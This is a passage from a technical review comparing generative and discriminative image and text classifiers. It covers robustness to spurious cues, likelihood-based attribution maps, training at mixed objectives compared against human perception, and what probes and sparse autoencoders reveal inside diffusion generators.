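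| CivilComments: toxic comment or not | Groups mentioned | 90.6% / 79.8% | 53.3% / 61.4% |

The generative classifier did better on all five shifted tests, but the size of its lead depends on which model it is compared with. On CelebA, a discriminative network trained with balanced classes scored almost the same as the generative classifier on the shifted test, at 68.9%, and reached 94.1% on familiar data.

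The image generators had 395 million parameters, against 26 million for ResNet-50, but larger discriminative networks did not close the gap. The generators also used a pretrained network to compress the images. When a simple compression fitted to each dataset replaced that network, accuracy fell to 61.7% on the shifted Waterbirds test, still far above 32.2%, and rose to 93.8% on Camelyon.

The most informative comparison trained one architecture on the CivilComments data and changed only what it learned to predict. A model that predicted the label from the text got 35.7% accuracy on the worst group, and one that predicted the text and then the label got 35.4%. A model that was given the label first and predicted the text got 61.4%. Learning to model the text therefore didn't prevent the shortcut unless the classifier also used p(x|y) to make its decision. This means a hybrid model can model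 its inputs in detail and still choose labels based on a single cue. In this comparison, using p(x|y) also lowered accuracy on familiar data from 91.7% to 79.8%.

Measurements of the training gradients suggest why. Once a discriminative model can label most comments correctly from the misleading cue, its loss on those comments is close to zero, so it learns little more from them. A generative model can always predict the words a little better, so it keeps learning from those comments.

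A generative classifier can model every feature without giving each one equal weight. The researchers illustrate this with two classes, labelled +1 and −1. A core feature equals the label plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.15, a misleading feature matches the label 90% of the time, and another 1,024 features are pure noise. Linear discriminant analysis, the generative method, gave the misleading feature almost no weight after 16 examples. Logistic regression relied on that feature until there were thousands of examples.

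This preference arises because linear discriminant analysis, like Gaussian naive Bayes, divides by a feature's variance within each class. With plenty of data, a typical value of the core feature therefore adds 2/0.15², or about 89, to the log-odds, while the misleading feature adds 4.4. If the standard deviation of the core feature rises to 0.6, its contribution drops to 5.6, and the misleading feature determines the prediction in 37% of the cases where the two disagree. In the experiments, the generative method did worse than logistic regression at this setting, on both familiar and shifted data. Its advantage thus depends on a core feature that varies little within each class. The generative method also tended to do worse when the noise features were weak, because logistic regression then had little to overfit.

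Robustness also depends on the kind of shift. Li and colleagues found that their ImageNet diffusion classifier did unusually well on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that a ResNet-50 had got wrong, scoring 30.2% compared with 20.8% for the best discriminative model. But a set chosen from one discriminative network's mistakes may be harder for similar networks, and two other shifted datasets showed no such benefit. The VAR classifier did worse than ResNet-50 on sketches, where the diffusion classifier did well. The VAR researchers conclude that the diffusion classifier's robustness probably comes from training on noisy images, not from the generative objective. Training on noisy images can't explain the CivilComments result, which involved no such noise. A cleaner test would vary only the objective within one network, as *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* does.

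### Explaining a decision by likelihood ratios

A generative classifier provides likelihoods as well as label probabilities. *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification* (2020) points out that when the classifier is unsure, these likelihoods can show whether the image fits both classes or neither. This only works if the likelihoods are sound, and there is reason for caution because Glow assigned higher likelihoods to images of house numbers than to photographs like those it was trained on.

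The likelihoods can also show where in the image the evidence lies. In a VAR model, the comparison between two labels is a sum over tokens:

log [p(x|y₁) / p(x|y₂)] = Σₖ log [ p(rₖ|coarser grids, y₁) / p(rₖ|coarser grids, y₂) ]

where rₖ is a token. Naive Bayes has a similar sum, with one term per feature. Each token belongs to a place in the image, so researchers can plot the terms as a map. A diffusion classifier allows the same kind of split, because a squared error is a sum over pixels, or over positions in a compressed image.

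To explain a single label, *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* maps the log ratio of each image token's probability with the label to its probability without it. If the two sets of probabilities are consistent, Bayes' rule makes the sum of these log ratios equal to log [p(y|x)/p(y)]. The map therefore concerns only that label, unlike a logit's gradient. For a photograph of a little blue heron, the map highlighted areas of the bird, and subtracting the map for "goose" showed which areas favoured "little blue heron" over "goose". For a photograph of a green mamba, the label was due to the snake's head, not the green leaf behind it.

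The researchers tested the maps by adding or removing tokens in order of importance and tracking the probability of the correct label. They compared them with LIME, a general method that removes many random sets of tokens and fits a simple model to the results. In the test that added tokens, LIME scored 0.979 and the maps 0.845 (higher is better). After the fine-tuning, the maps were slightly ahead, 0.944 to 0.939.

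But the researchers "removed" a token by leaving its term out of a sum that the program had already computed, without running the network on a changed image. They did this to avoid unnatural inputs, which is reasonable, but the test therefore measures only how well a map predicts partial sums of the output. If someone painted over the heron's neck, the probabilities of all the finer tokens could change as well.

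The credit each token gets also depends on the order of prediction. Suppose two tokens are always identical, and their value has probability 0.8 for herons and 0.2 for geese. If the model predicts them one after the other, the first contributes log 4, or 1.39, and the second contributes nothing, because the first already determines it under either label. The total is correct, whereas naive Bayes would count the evidence twice. Reversing the order would give all the credit to the other token. VAR models predict coarse grids first, so a fine detail may get a low value only because a coarse token already made it predictable.

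These maps exactly describe the final step of the decision, in which a program adds up terms and compares the totals, but they don't show how the network computed each term. For example, given a picture with a small yellow sphere and a larger grey object, Imagen often chose "a gray sphere" over "a yellow sphere". Clark and Jaini suspect that in a very noisy image, knowing the colour of the largest area helps most in predicting the noise, even if the caption gives that colour to the wrong object. If so, a map of the errors would correctly place the evidence on the grey object. But we would have to look at the activations to tell whether the network had failed to connect the colour with the sphere, or had connected them but still predicted the noise better when the caption gave the grey object's colour.

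Generated samples have a similar limit. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* recommends them as a built-in check on what a classifier has learned. As training on CelebA went on, a sample from fixed starting noise turned into a blond man, which suggests that the model now tied hair colour less closely to gender. But the classifier was already 90% accurate when its samples still had obvious flaws. A sample also shows only what the model expects under one label, so a feature it expects equally under both can appear in every picture without affecting the decision.

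## One network trained at eleven mixtures of the two objectives

In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega and colleagues trained one network on eleven mixtures of the generative and discriminative objectives and compared each version with people. Image generators and ordinary classifiers usually differ in architecture, size and training data as well as in objective, so comparing them can't show which difference makes one behave more like people. Vision scientists care which it is because they have argued for decades over whether the brain maps images directly to labels or relies on an internal model of the world. Some of them now regard this as a false choice, according to the Simons Foundation's *Reaching Across the Aisle to Find the Algorithms of Vision*.

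### Varying only the objective

The network is a JEM, a classifier whose logits also define a density over images. Its objective has a discriminative part L_D, the average of log p(y|x), and a generative part L_G, the average of log p(x). Training maximizes

α · (‖∇L_D‖ / ‖∇L_G‖) · L_G + (1 − α) · L_D

where ‖∇L‖ is the length of that part's gradient with respect to the network's parameters. At α = 0 the network learns only to predict labels, and at α = 1 it learns only to model images. The other nine versions lie between them in steps of 0.1.

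The ratio of gradient lengths corrects for gradients that can differ in length by orders of magnitude. If the generative gradient were 100 times as long as the discriminative one, an uncorrected mixture would be about 99% generative at α = 0.5 and still 92% generative at α = 0.1. With the correction, the generative part gets a tenth of the total weight at α = 0.1. The correction also makes training more stable.

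Each test needs suitable training data, so there are three sets of networks: one trained on ImageNet, one on CIFAR-10 and one on computer-rendered surfaces. The ImageNet networks take compressed codes from a pretrained autoencoder as input instead of pixels, to keep the computation manageable.

### Six comparisons with people

| Test | What the researchers compared with people | Best α |
|---|---|---|
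| Perceptual similarity | Which distorted image patch looks closer to the original | 0.6 |
| Gloss | How shiny a surface looks | 0.5 |
| Uncertainty | How labels for a photograph divide between classes | 0.8 |
| Error consistency | Which distorted images lead to mistakes | About 0.5 to 0.6 |
| Shape bias | Whether shape or texture decides the label when they conflict | About 0.5 to 0.6 |
| Attribution maps | Which regions matter for recognising the object | 0.3 |

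To test perceptual similarity, the researchers measured the distance between two patches by comparing the activations each patch produced. The version at α = 0.6 agreed with people's choices more often than any other model in the comparison. On a related test of whether people notice a distortion at all, it scored 57.5%, just below the best discriminative network at 58.4%.

The uncertainty test uses CIFAR-10H, which provides about 51 human labels for each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. It measures the cross-entropy between people's labels and the network's probabilities, where lower is better. If 80% of people choose "cat" and 20% choose "dog", a network that gives the same percentages scores 0.50, while one that gives "cat" 99% and "dog" 1% scores 0.93. The version at α = 0.8 did best, without any training on these human labels. But a network could also improve its score by becoming less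 confident about every photograph, so the result doesn't prove that the network is less certain specifically about the photographs people disagree on.

The hybrids had higher error consistency than either endpoint, though lower than the large generators Imagen and Stable Diffusion. Small differences on this measure are unreliable. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, reanalysed 52 networks tested on the same benchmark and found that the 95% confidence intervals of neighbouring networks in the ranking always overlapped. Chang Ortega and colleagues based their error bars on only two training runs per mixture, so the exact position of the peak is uncertain.

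Shape bias rose steadily with α, without a clear peak, and came close to 0.7 in the best hybrids, well above the ordinary classifiers AlexNet and ResNet-50. The researchers still place the optimum near the middle, presumably because their comparison also considers accuracy. They suggest that texture is often enough to predict a label, whereas a model of whole images has to capture their overall shape.

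The test itself is disputed. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) points out that images with conflicting cues show which cue a network favors, not how much it depends on each in ordinary photographs. Using a different set of images, *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) measured a texture reliance of 0.49 for a ResNet-50 whose texture preference on the usual test is 0.77.

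### Refining an image before classifying it

A JEM's density can also be used to change its classifications after training. Chang Ortega and colleagues took images with conflicting shape and texture and used Langevin dynamics to move them towards higher density before classifying them. This raised shape bias in networks with α of at least 0.3 and had almost no effect at α = 0. At high α, the Langevin steps weakened fine texture but preserved overall shape.

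That description also fits a blur. Wolff and colleagues raised the shape bias of a standard ResNet-101 to 0.8 just by blurring its test images. The Langevin steps may therefore work partly by blurring the images, and giving the network at α = 0 equally blurred images would help test this. Blurring the test images can't explain why shape bias rises with α before any refinement, since every network then receives the same images.

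### The gloss result reversed

The gloss test repeats an experiment whose results had favoured generative learning. In *Unsupervised learning predicts human perception and misperception of gloss*, Storrs, Anderson and Fleming (2021) rendered 10,000 images of bumpy surfaces, some matte and some glossy, under six kinds of lighting. They trained a generative network called a PixelVAE to compress and predict these images without labels, and a ResNet to label them as glossy or matte. Each network summarised an image in ten numbers. They then used a linear classifier to separate glossy from matte surfaces based on those numbers, and took an image's distance from the classifier's boundary as its predicted gloss.

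Both networks' summaries separated the two kinds of surface with over 99% accuracy. But on 50 new surfaces, the PixelVAE's predictions explained 84% of the variation in people's ratings, the surfaces' true reflectance explained 73%, and the ResNet's predictions explained 40%. People often think a bumpier surface is glossier even when the material is the same. The PixelVAE predicted the general pattern of these errors in 18 of 20 image sequences, while the ResNet's predictions mostly went in the opposite direction.

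Storrs and colleagues varied the depth and training settings of both networks, and every PixelVAE that trained successfully beat every ResNet. But the two objectives were still in different architectures. Chang Ortega and colleagues put both into one architecture and found that the purely discriminative network matched people better than the purely generative one. The version at α = 0.5 matched people better than either, and better than the PixelVAE and the ResNet. The lighting and the depth of the bumps were also easiest to recover from that version's representation.

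Chang Ortega and colleagues conclude that the PixelVAE's original advantage came from its architecture. Alternatively, JEM training may be a poor way to learn a generative model, because it relies on an approximate sampler and the architecture was designed for classification. Holding the architecture fixed removes one confound, but it can also disadvantage the objective less suited to that architecture.

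Agreement about gloss may not require a model of the world. For *Human gloss perception reproduced by tiny neural networks*, Morimoto, Akbarinia and colleagues (2026) collected 295 people's judgements of 3,888 images. A network with a single filter, trained on these judgements, correlated at 0.65 with people's answers on new images. Its filter responds mainly to bright spots and diagonal streaks. A much deeper network, trained on true reflectance with many additional images, correlated at about 0.9 with true reflectance but at less than 0.5 with people's answers. The single-filter network learned from human answers, unlike the PixelVAE and the JEMs, so its success doesn't explain theirs, but it does mean that a network could match people on this task by picking up fairly simple features of highlights.

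### Why the endpoints lose

The network at α = 1 had little chance of doing well on half of the tests, because it never learns which logit stands for which class. Its answers are therefore arbitrary on tests that score class labels, as those of uncertainty, error consistency and shape bias do. Klein and colleagues show that a large gap in accuracy also limits error consistency. If people are right on 72% of images and a network guesses correctly on one in 16, their error consistency can't exceed about 0.05.

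The other three tests use activations or gradients instead of class answers, and the generative endpoint did worse on those too, so the missing labels don't explain the whole result. For gloss, however, the researchers chose when to stop training this network based on the quality of its generated images, and its representation may match people best at a different point in training.

"Purely generative" also has a narrow meaning here. The network at α = 1 models only p(x), whereas naive Bayes and diffusion classifiers model p(x|y), which requires labels. Ng and Jordan define a generative classifier as one that models p(x,y). Training a JEM to do this uses both log p(y|x) and log p(x), so it falls between the endpoints, at a point that depends on the lengths of the two gradients. The success of the mixtures is therefore not evidence against generative classifiers.

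Training on autoencoder codes instead of pixels is a smaller concern. An ImageNet network trained on pixels with labels alone had almost the same accuracy as the one trained on codes, and the autoencoder without a JEM matched people less closely than the hybrids did. These checks don't establish that the best mixture would be the same for pixels, but the CIFAR-10 and gloss networks used pixels and also did best at mixtures between the two endpoints.

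The large differences in the best mixture between tests are harder to explain. Chang Ortega and colleagues propose that people mark the regions that best separate categories, which favours discriminative learning, but disagree about labels when an image is unusual, which favours a model of p(x). They acknowledge that they formed these explanations after seeing the results. The best values of 0.3 and 0.8 also come from networks of different sizes trained on different data, so the difference may not be due to the task. Testing several abilities in the same eleven networks would avoid this problem. The four ImageNet tests come close to this, and their best values range from 0.3 to about 0.6.

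### Images designed to make classifiers disagree

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, had already compared a JEM with a discriminative network of the same architecture. Most good classifiers agree on ordinary photographs, so the researchers made images on which two classifiers disagreed. They started from noise and followed the gradient of a score that is high when classifier A recognises one class and classifier B another:

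min{ p_A(a), 1 − p_A(b), p_B(b), 1 − p_B(a) }

Here p_A(a) is the probability that classifier A gives to class a. Suppose A gives "7" a probability of 0.9 and "3" a probability of 0.05, while B gives "7" a probability of 0.1 and "3" a probability of 0.8. The score is then 0.8, which is high enough for the image to count as controversial. People rated how likely each class was to be present, so they could also reject both answers.

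When both classifiers were ordinary discriminative networks, people usually saw nothing recognisable. For handwritten digits, a generative classifier with a separate model of each digit best predicted people's ratings. Ten separate discriminative networks, one per digit, didn't produce the same benefit. For CIFAR-10, the JEM did best of seven models.

These rankings combine controversial and ordinary images. On the controversial CIFAR-10 images alone, the JEM did not significantly outperform two classifiers with robust training. On ordinary photographs, a discriminative network pretrained on ImageNet predicted people's ratings best. No model predicted a person's ratings as well as other people's ratings did. Golan and colleagues also used the JEM to adjust each input 20 times towards higher likelihood before classifying it, a step its discriminative counterpart lacked. The JEM's advantage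 may come partly from that step and not only from its training.

### Maps that match people's

The attribution test bears most directly on interpretability. It compares the network's attribution maps with ClickMe, a dataset in which people marked the regions of ImageNet photographs that they found most useful for recognising the object. The score is the rank correlation between the network's map and people's, divided by how well people agree with one another. The network's maps were scattered at α = 0, concentrated on the object at α = 0.3 and less focused at higher values.

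Chang Ortega and colleagues treat this test as a measure of which visual evidence a network uses. But a map that matches people's maps is plausible, not necessarily faithful. According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a faithful map must identify all the regions that substantially affect the output, and no others. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow, its faithful map highlights the snow and matches people's maps poorly. In a real case from *GLIMPSE* (2025), a model answered a question correctly, but its map highlighted the surface and lines of a sports court, while people looked at the players.

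A neater map can even be less faithful. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) compared Grad-CAM, whose maps spread over the whole hand and beyond, with a variant whose maps fitted tightly around the fingers. Grad-CAM did better on every measure of faithfulness. When the network received only the regions highlighted by the tighter maps, its confidence fell by 97% on average, though part of that drop may reflect how little of the picture was left.

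A network can also agree with ClickMe for reasons other than its natural strategy. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (2022) notes that the average human map is brightest near the centre, probably because objects are usually there. A map that always favoured the centre would therefore show some agreement whatever the network computed. Researchers can also train a network to agree. When *Learning what and where to attend* (2018) added people's maps to the training objective, the network's features explained 88% of the variation in those maps, up from 63%.

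Another problem is that Chang Ortega and colleagues' formula for the maps appears to use the gradient of the energy, carried back to pixels through the autoencoder's decoder, rather than the gradient of a class's log-odds. Adding the same amount to every logit changes a JEM's energy but not its choice of label. If so, the maps show what makes an image more or less typical, which the network at α = 0 was never trained to represent. Its scattered map is therefore poor evidence that it relies on the wrong parts of the image when it chooses a label.

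This could also explain why the match with people declines above α = 0.3. A better model of whole images has to respond to their backgrounds, which people rarely mark as useful for naming an object. Researchers could test whether the mixture changes the evidence the network uses to label images by mapping the gradient of the log-odds at each α, then altering the highlighted regions and measuring how much the label probabilities change. The replacements should look natural, because filling regions with a fixed colour can distort the result.

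## What image generators represent internally

A JEM represents object classes because predicting labels is part of its objective. An image generator trained without labels has no such objective, but generating a convincing image of a dog may require much of the same information as recognising one. Bau and colleagues found units in GAN generators that corresponded to doors and trees. Most research on what image generators represent now examines diffusion models.

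### Reading class labels from a diffusion model

Xiang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Denoising Diffusion Autoencoders are Unified Self-supervised Learners*, applied linear probes to diffusion models trained without labels to generate images. They added noise to each photograph, ran it through the network once, and trained a probe on one layer's activations, averaged over all positions in the image. They repeated this for many combinations of layer and noise level and reported the best result.

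On CIFAR-10, the best probe was 95.9% accurate, close to the 96.3% of a standard discriminative network. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set with 200 classes, the probe reached 50.0%, compared with 69.3% for the discriminative network. Models that generated better images usually had better features. For example, a probe on an older diffusion model that generated worse images reached only 88.5% on CIFAR-10.

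However, how well a model generates images is only loosely connected to how well its features support recognition. When Xiang and colleagues cut the number of noise levels in training from 1,000 to 64, the model could no longer produce meaningful images, but its best probe accuracy fell by less than 3 percentage points. In longer training runs, the images kept improving after probe accuracy had peaked. *Deconstructing Denoising Diffusion Models for Self-Supervised Learning* (2024) simplified a diffusion model until it was almost a classical denoising autoencoder, and its features remained competitive. Adding the noise to a compressed version of the image instead of the pixels was critical. Much of what a probe finds may therefore come from learning to remove noise, whether or not the network learns a good model of p(x).

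ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, is a harder test. *RepFlow* (Zeng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) searched the layers and noise levels of two recent generators trained without labels. The best probe reached 58.02% for SiT, which works on compressed image codes, and 61.79% for JiT, which works on pixels. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports 84.5% for a probe on DINOv2-B. DINOv2 is a family of encoders, networks that turn an image into a representation. It also learned from photographs without labels, but its training rewards similar representations for similar images and does not involve generating images. Zheng and colleagues also probed compressed codes of the kind SiT works on and got only about 8%, so SiT's own layers must account for most of its probe accuracy.

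### Why middle layers and moderate noise work best

Probe accuracy usually rises through the first layers and falls towards the last. *Representation Alignment for Generation* (Yu, Kwak and colleagues, 2024) found that accuracy in a 28-layer SiT peaked at layer 20 and then declined quickly. The paper suggests that the last layers have to discard some category information to produce fine detail.

What a network is trained to predict also affects what it represents. *Residual-Stream Burden Shapes Representation Learning in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) probed a pixel generator that predicts a velocity, the difference between the noise and the image. For images that were half noise, the last probe was 4.56% accurate. A similar generator that predicts the clean image kept much more class information. A likely reason is that a network predicting the velocity has to carry the noise through to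 its output, which leaves less room for other information.

The effect of noise is more surprising, since adding noise to a photograph can only remove information. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Representation Dynamics of Diffusion Models via Low-Dimensional Modeling*, explain it with a simple model of images. Each image has a class part, with variance 1 along a few directions specific to its class, and small details with a standard deviation of δ. If the added noise has standard deviation σ, and the class is clear, the best denoiser multiplies the two parts by

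class part: 1 / (1 + σ²)    details: δ² / (δ² + σ²)

With δ = 0.1 and σ = 0.1, the denoiser keeps 99% of the class part and 50% of the details. At σ = 0.3, it keeps 92% of the class part and 10% of the details. The noise makes the details useless for reconstruction, so the network discards them, and the class part stands out more clearly in its activations. With much more noise, the network can no longer identify which class's directions to keep, and the advantage disappears. Probe accuracy therefore peaks at an intermediate noise level.

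This account also predicts that the best noise level depends on the task, and it does. For the ImageNet probes, Zeng and colleagues got the best results from SiT with 30% noise and from JiT with 50%. *Diffusion Representations for Fine-Grained Image Classification* (2026) used probes to identify kinds of plankton, which can differ in small details. Accuracy peaked at a very low noise level and dropped sharply beyond it. In *Abra*, Chickering, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that about 70% noise worked best for text-to-image models trained on larger pictures. Picture size may explain the difference, because neighbouring pixels in a large picture repeat much of the information, so the same proportion of noise hides less.

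Li and colleagues also found that the peak depends on the model learning the distribution, not just its training examples. As a model began to memorise its training images, the peak gradually disappeared, and probe accuracy instead fell steadily as noise increased from its lowest level.

### Depth and foreground in Stable Diffusion

A probe for class labels tests for something that people chose to ask about. In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) instead tested whether Stable Diffusion represents information that a generator would plausibly need to draw a scene: how far away each part is, and which parts belong to the main object. The version they tested had learned from flat images and captions, with no information about depth.

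They generated 1,000 pictures in 15 denoising steps each and discarded those that were offensive, corrupted, lacking in depth or without a clear main object. That left 617, of which 246 served to train the probes and 371 to test them. Because generated pictures have no true depth, Chen and colleagues ran two existing vision models on the finished pictures to get a depth map and an outline of the main object. They then trained a separate linear probe for each self-attention layer at each step. (Self-attention layers let every part of the image draw on information from every other part.)

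They scored the outlines with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area of overlap divided by the sum of the two areas. Two outlines of equal size that overlap by half score 0.5. For depth they used the root mean squared error, where lower is better.

| Source of the activations | Outline, step 5 | Outline, step 15 | Depth error, step 5 | Depth error, step 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's denoising network | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
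| Network that compresses the images | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Denoising network with random weights (best layer) | – | 0.30 | – | 0.95 |

A probe with access to many activations can find patterns by chance, but the comparison with random weights shows that chance explains little of this result.

The probes could roughly outline the main object at the second step, and their accuracy hardly improved after the fifth, when the picture still looks like noise to a person. The vision model that had supplied the depth maps failed on the partly denoised pictures until step 11, though the comparison is a little unfair because that model was trained on clean photographs and the denoising network is designed for noisy ones. The starting noise and the prompt determine the finished picture, so the layout is fixed in principle before the first step. The probes' early success means that the network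 has already computed the layout and represents it in a form that a linear classifier can read.

To find out whether the network uses this information, Chen and colleagues intervened on it:

1. Take the outline of the main object and shift it by 90 to 120 pixels both horizontally and vertically.
2. At each of the first five steps, adjust the activations along the probe's gradient until the probe reads the shifted outline.
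3. Let the network finish the picture from the adjusted activations, with the same prompt and starting noise.
4. Outline the main object in the new picture and compare it with the shifted outline.

In 1,855 attempts, the median Dice coefficient between the shifted outline and the object in the edited picture was 0.69. The original pictures would have scored 0.46, because the shifted outline still overlaps the object's old position. The same procedure with depth maps lowered the median error from 1.02 to 0.63. A series of such edits moved a motorbike across a picture.

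These results are good evidence that the denoising network uses the information the probes decode, although adjusting the activations by the same amount in random directions would have been a useful control. Interventions on later steps couldn't effectively move the object because the layout was already fixed by then. Probes can still decode the layout accurately in the last steps, but that doesn't show that changing the decoded information would change the image.

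### Sparse autoencoders

Chen and colleagues had to decide in advance to look for depth, but sparse autoencoders let researchers find features without specifying them first. *One-Step is Enough* (2024) was the first to apply the method to a text-to-image diffusion model. It used SDXL Turbo, which can produce an image in a single step, and so avoided the problem of activations changing between steps. The researchers trained the autoencoders on the update that each of several transformer blocks adds to the network's running state, so each feature describes what a block contributes rather than everything the state contains.

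Many of the features were interpretable, and switching one on changed the picture in a corresponding way. The features also differed between blocks, which suggests that the blocks specialise. Without further training, the autoencoders worked on SDXL Turbo run with four steps and on SDXL, the slower model that SDXL Turbo is based on.

In a diffusion model, a feature's label is not very informative unless it specifies when in the generation process the label applies. If a feature represents an object's position, activating it in the first few steps might move the object, while activating it near the end would probably have no effect. Single-step generation makes this problem harder to see because the network determines both layout and detail in one pass. As with GAN generators, steering at any step shows what a feature contributes to an image, not how the feature would help classify one.

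### From image generator to general vision system

Probes find information about depth and outlines that the generator doesn't output. *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners* (2026) trained a generator to output it by representing the answers to vision tasks as images. For example, a depth map can use colour to show distance, and a coloured area can show an outline.

The researchers continued training Nano Banana Pro, Google's image generator, on its original data mixed with a small amount of data from vision tasks. The resulting model, Vision Banana, matched or beat specialised systems that also hadn't trained on the test datasets, including Segment Anything Model 3 for outlining objects and the Depth Anything models for estimating distances in physical units. The researchers compare this to language models, which learn to write text and then need only modest further training to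 answer questions about it.

The extra training was small, so most of what Vision Banana needs was probably already in the generator. This is stronger evidence of useful knowledge than a probe on 617 pictures, but weaker evidence about how the original generator works internally. Further training changes the network, so Vision Banana may represent depth more clearly than Nano Banana Pro does, or in a different part of the network.

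### Lending a generator a recogniser's features

Yu and colleagues measured a large gap between the features of SiT and those of DINOv2, and suspected that learning good features was what made training a generator so slow. Their method, representation alignment (REPA), supplies the features from outside. The generator receives a noisy image as usual, while a frozen DINOv2 network receives the clean one. Training then minimises

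denoising loss − λ · average over patches of sim( yₙ, h(sₙ) )

where yₙ is DINOv2's representation of patch n of the clean image, sₙ is the generator's activation for the same patch, h is a small network that translates between the two, and sim measures similarity. The weight λ sets how much the alignment counts. After training, the generator works without DINOv2.

On ImageNet, the largest SiT reached an FID (lower is better) of 8.3 after 7 million training steps. With REPA, it reached 7.9 after 400,000 steps, 17.5 times fewer, and 5.9 after 4 million. This comparison doesn't count the computation used to train DINOv2.

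Aligning an early layer worked best. In a 24-layer SiT, alignment at layer 8 gave an FID of 10.0 and a probe accuracy of 68.1%. Alignment at layer 16 raised probe accuracy to 71.1% but worsened the FID to 12.1. Yu and colleagues think the later layers must be left unconstrained to model fine detail. As in the experiments of Xiang and colleagues, the best features for recognition did not produce the best images.

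Yu and colleagues also compared several encoders and concluded that those with higher probe accuracy made better teachers. Singh, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *What matters for Representation Alignment*, tested 27 encoders and found almost no such relationship. The correlation between an encoder's ImageNet accuracy and the generator's FID was only 0.26 in absolute value.

| Encoder used as teacher | Encoder's ImageNet accuracy | Generator's FID |
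|---|---|---|
| PE-Core-G | 82.8% | 32.3 |
| WebSSL-1B | 76.0% | 26.1 |
| PE-Spatial-B | 53.1% | 21.0 |

Spatial structure predicted the result much better, with correlations of about 0.85 or more. One of Singh and colleagues' measures of it is the average similarity between the representations of nearby patches minus that of distant patches. It is high when an encoder represents two patches of a dog's fur alike and a patch of the grass behind it differently. In an experiment, they added DINOv2's summary of the whole image to each patch's representation, which made the patches' representations more alike. The encoder's accuracy rose from 70.7% to 78.5%, but the generator's FID worsened from 19.2 to 25.4. Even SIFT and HOG, hand-designed descriptions of edges and local patterns that predate deep learning, improved the generator somewhat when used as teachers.

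So a generator may gain less from what DINOv2 encodes about the identity of objects than from what it encodes about which parts of a picture belong together. *Self-Supervised Flow Matching for Scalable Multi-Modal Synthesis* (Chefer, Esser and colleagues, 2026) also reports that larger and more accurate versions of DINO gave worse pictures than the small DINOv2-B, and that most of the external encoders tried for video and audio made results worse.

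Their alternative, Self-Flow, needs no outside encoder. It adds more noise to some parts of an image than to others, and trains the network to predict the activations that a slowly updated copy of itself produces from a cleaner version of the image. The network has to infer the noisier parts from the cleaner ones. Standard denoising rarely requires this, because neighbouring pixels usually provide enough information. Self-Flow reached an FID of 5.70 on ImageNet, slightly better than REPA's 5.89 after the same number of steps.

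Zeng and colleagues' RepFlow also avoids borrowing representations. It trains a second network to predict the generator's activations from a clean image with parts hidden, then uses that network's representations to guide the generator. This lowered SiT's FID from 32.83 to 19.43. Probes on the second network reached 68.06% with the guidance and 65.35% without it, compared with 58.02% for SiT's best layer. A network can thus learn more about classes from the generator's activations, taken together across layers and noise levels, than a probe on any one layer suggests.

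### Generating in an encoder's feature space

Zheng and colleagues went further than REPA and had the generator produce DINOv2 features directly. A separate decoder, trained to reconstruct photographs from their features, then converts the generated features into a picture. The decoder's reconstructions were better than those of the compression network that Stable Diffusion uses, although many researchers had assumed that encoders like DINOv2 discard too much detail to reconstruct images well.

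Standard generators failed at first. Each patch has 768 numbers, and adding noise spreads the data across all 768 dimensions, so a network with layers narrower than this can't represent what it has to predict. Zheng and colleagues proved this limit in a simplified setting, then used wider layers and adjusted the noise levels. Their best model reached an FID of 1.51 without guidance and 1.13 with it. Guidance strengthens the influence of the label or of the better of two models.

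The number of dimensions alone doesn't explain the success. Raw pixel patches also have 768 numbers, but the same type of generator reached an FID of 30.56 on those after 80 passes through the data, compared with 2.16 on DINOv2 features. The type of encoder matters too. *Where Does Generative Difficulty Reside?* (2026) found that DINOv2 features were much easier to generate than those of MAE, an encoder that learns by filling in hidden parts of images. MAE features give more accurate reconstructions, so how much detail features keep doesn't explain how easy they are to generate. Later work has compressed DINOv2 features into a short sequence to save computation, as in *Laminating Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion* (2026), and extended the approach to generating images from text.

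### What borrowed features say about convergence

REPA and training on DINOv2 features both make a generator resemble a recogniser, but neither resemblance is evidence that generative and discriminative training converge by themselves. REPA includes the similarity in its objective, and a generator of DINOv2 features receives those features as input. *Residual-Stream Burden Shapes Representation Learning in Diffusion Transformers* reports 81.07% accuracy for the last probe of such a generator at 50% noise, compared with 4.56% for the pixel generator. But DINOv2's features give 84.5% accuracy before any generator has processed them. Researchers who probe a recent generator should therefore check whether it was trained with an outside encoder and, if so, probe that encoder as a baseline.

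Generators trained without external features provide better evidence, but it is mixed. Yu and colleagues found that SiT's features resembled DINOv2's more than MAE's features did, and that the similarity grew with model size and training time. Even after 7 million steps, it was still well below the similarity between DINOv2 and MoCov3, another encoder trained to recognise similar images. If generative training quickly produced the same features, training the generator to match them would not save so many steps. The benefit from matching suggests that the features suit both recognition and generation, but the gains from SIFT and HOG call for caution because they contain no knowledge of object categories.

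### Do capable models converge?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that neural networks are representing data in increasingly similar ways, even across different kinds of data, and are approaching a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind appearances. Their main evidence is that when vision models are given images and language models are given the matching captions, larger models agree more on which items are similar.

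Two networks may have different numbers of units, so researchers can't compare their activations directly. Instead, they usually compare nearest neighbours. For each item, they find the k most similar items according to each network and calculate the fraction that appear on both lists. If k is 10 and the lists share three items, the overlap is 0.3. With 1,000 items, chance alone would give about 0.01. Yu and colleagues used a related measure to compare SiT with DINOv2.

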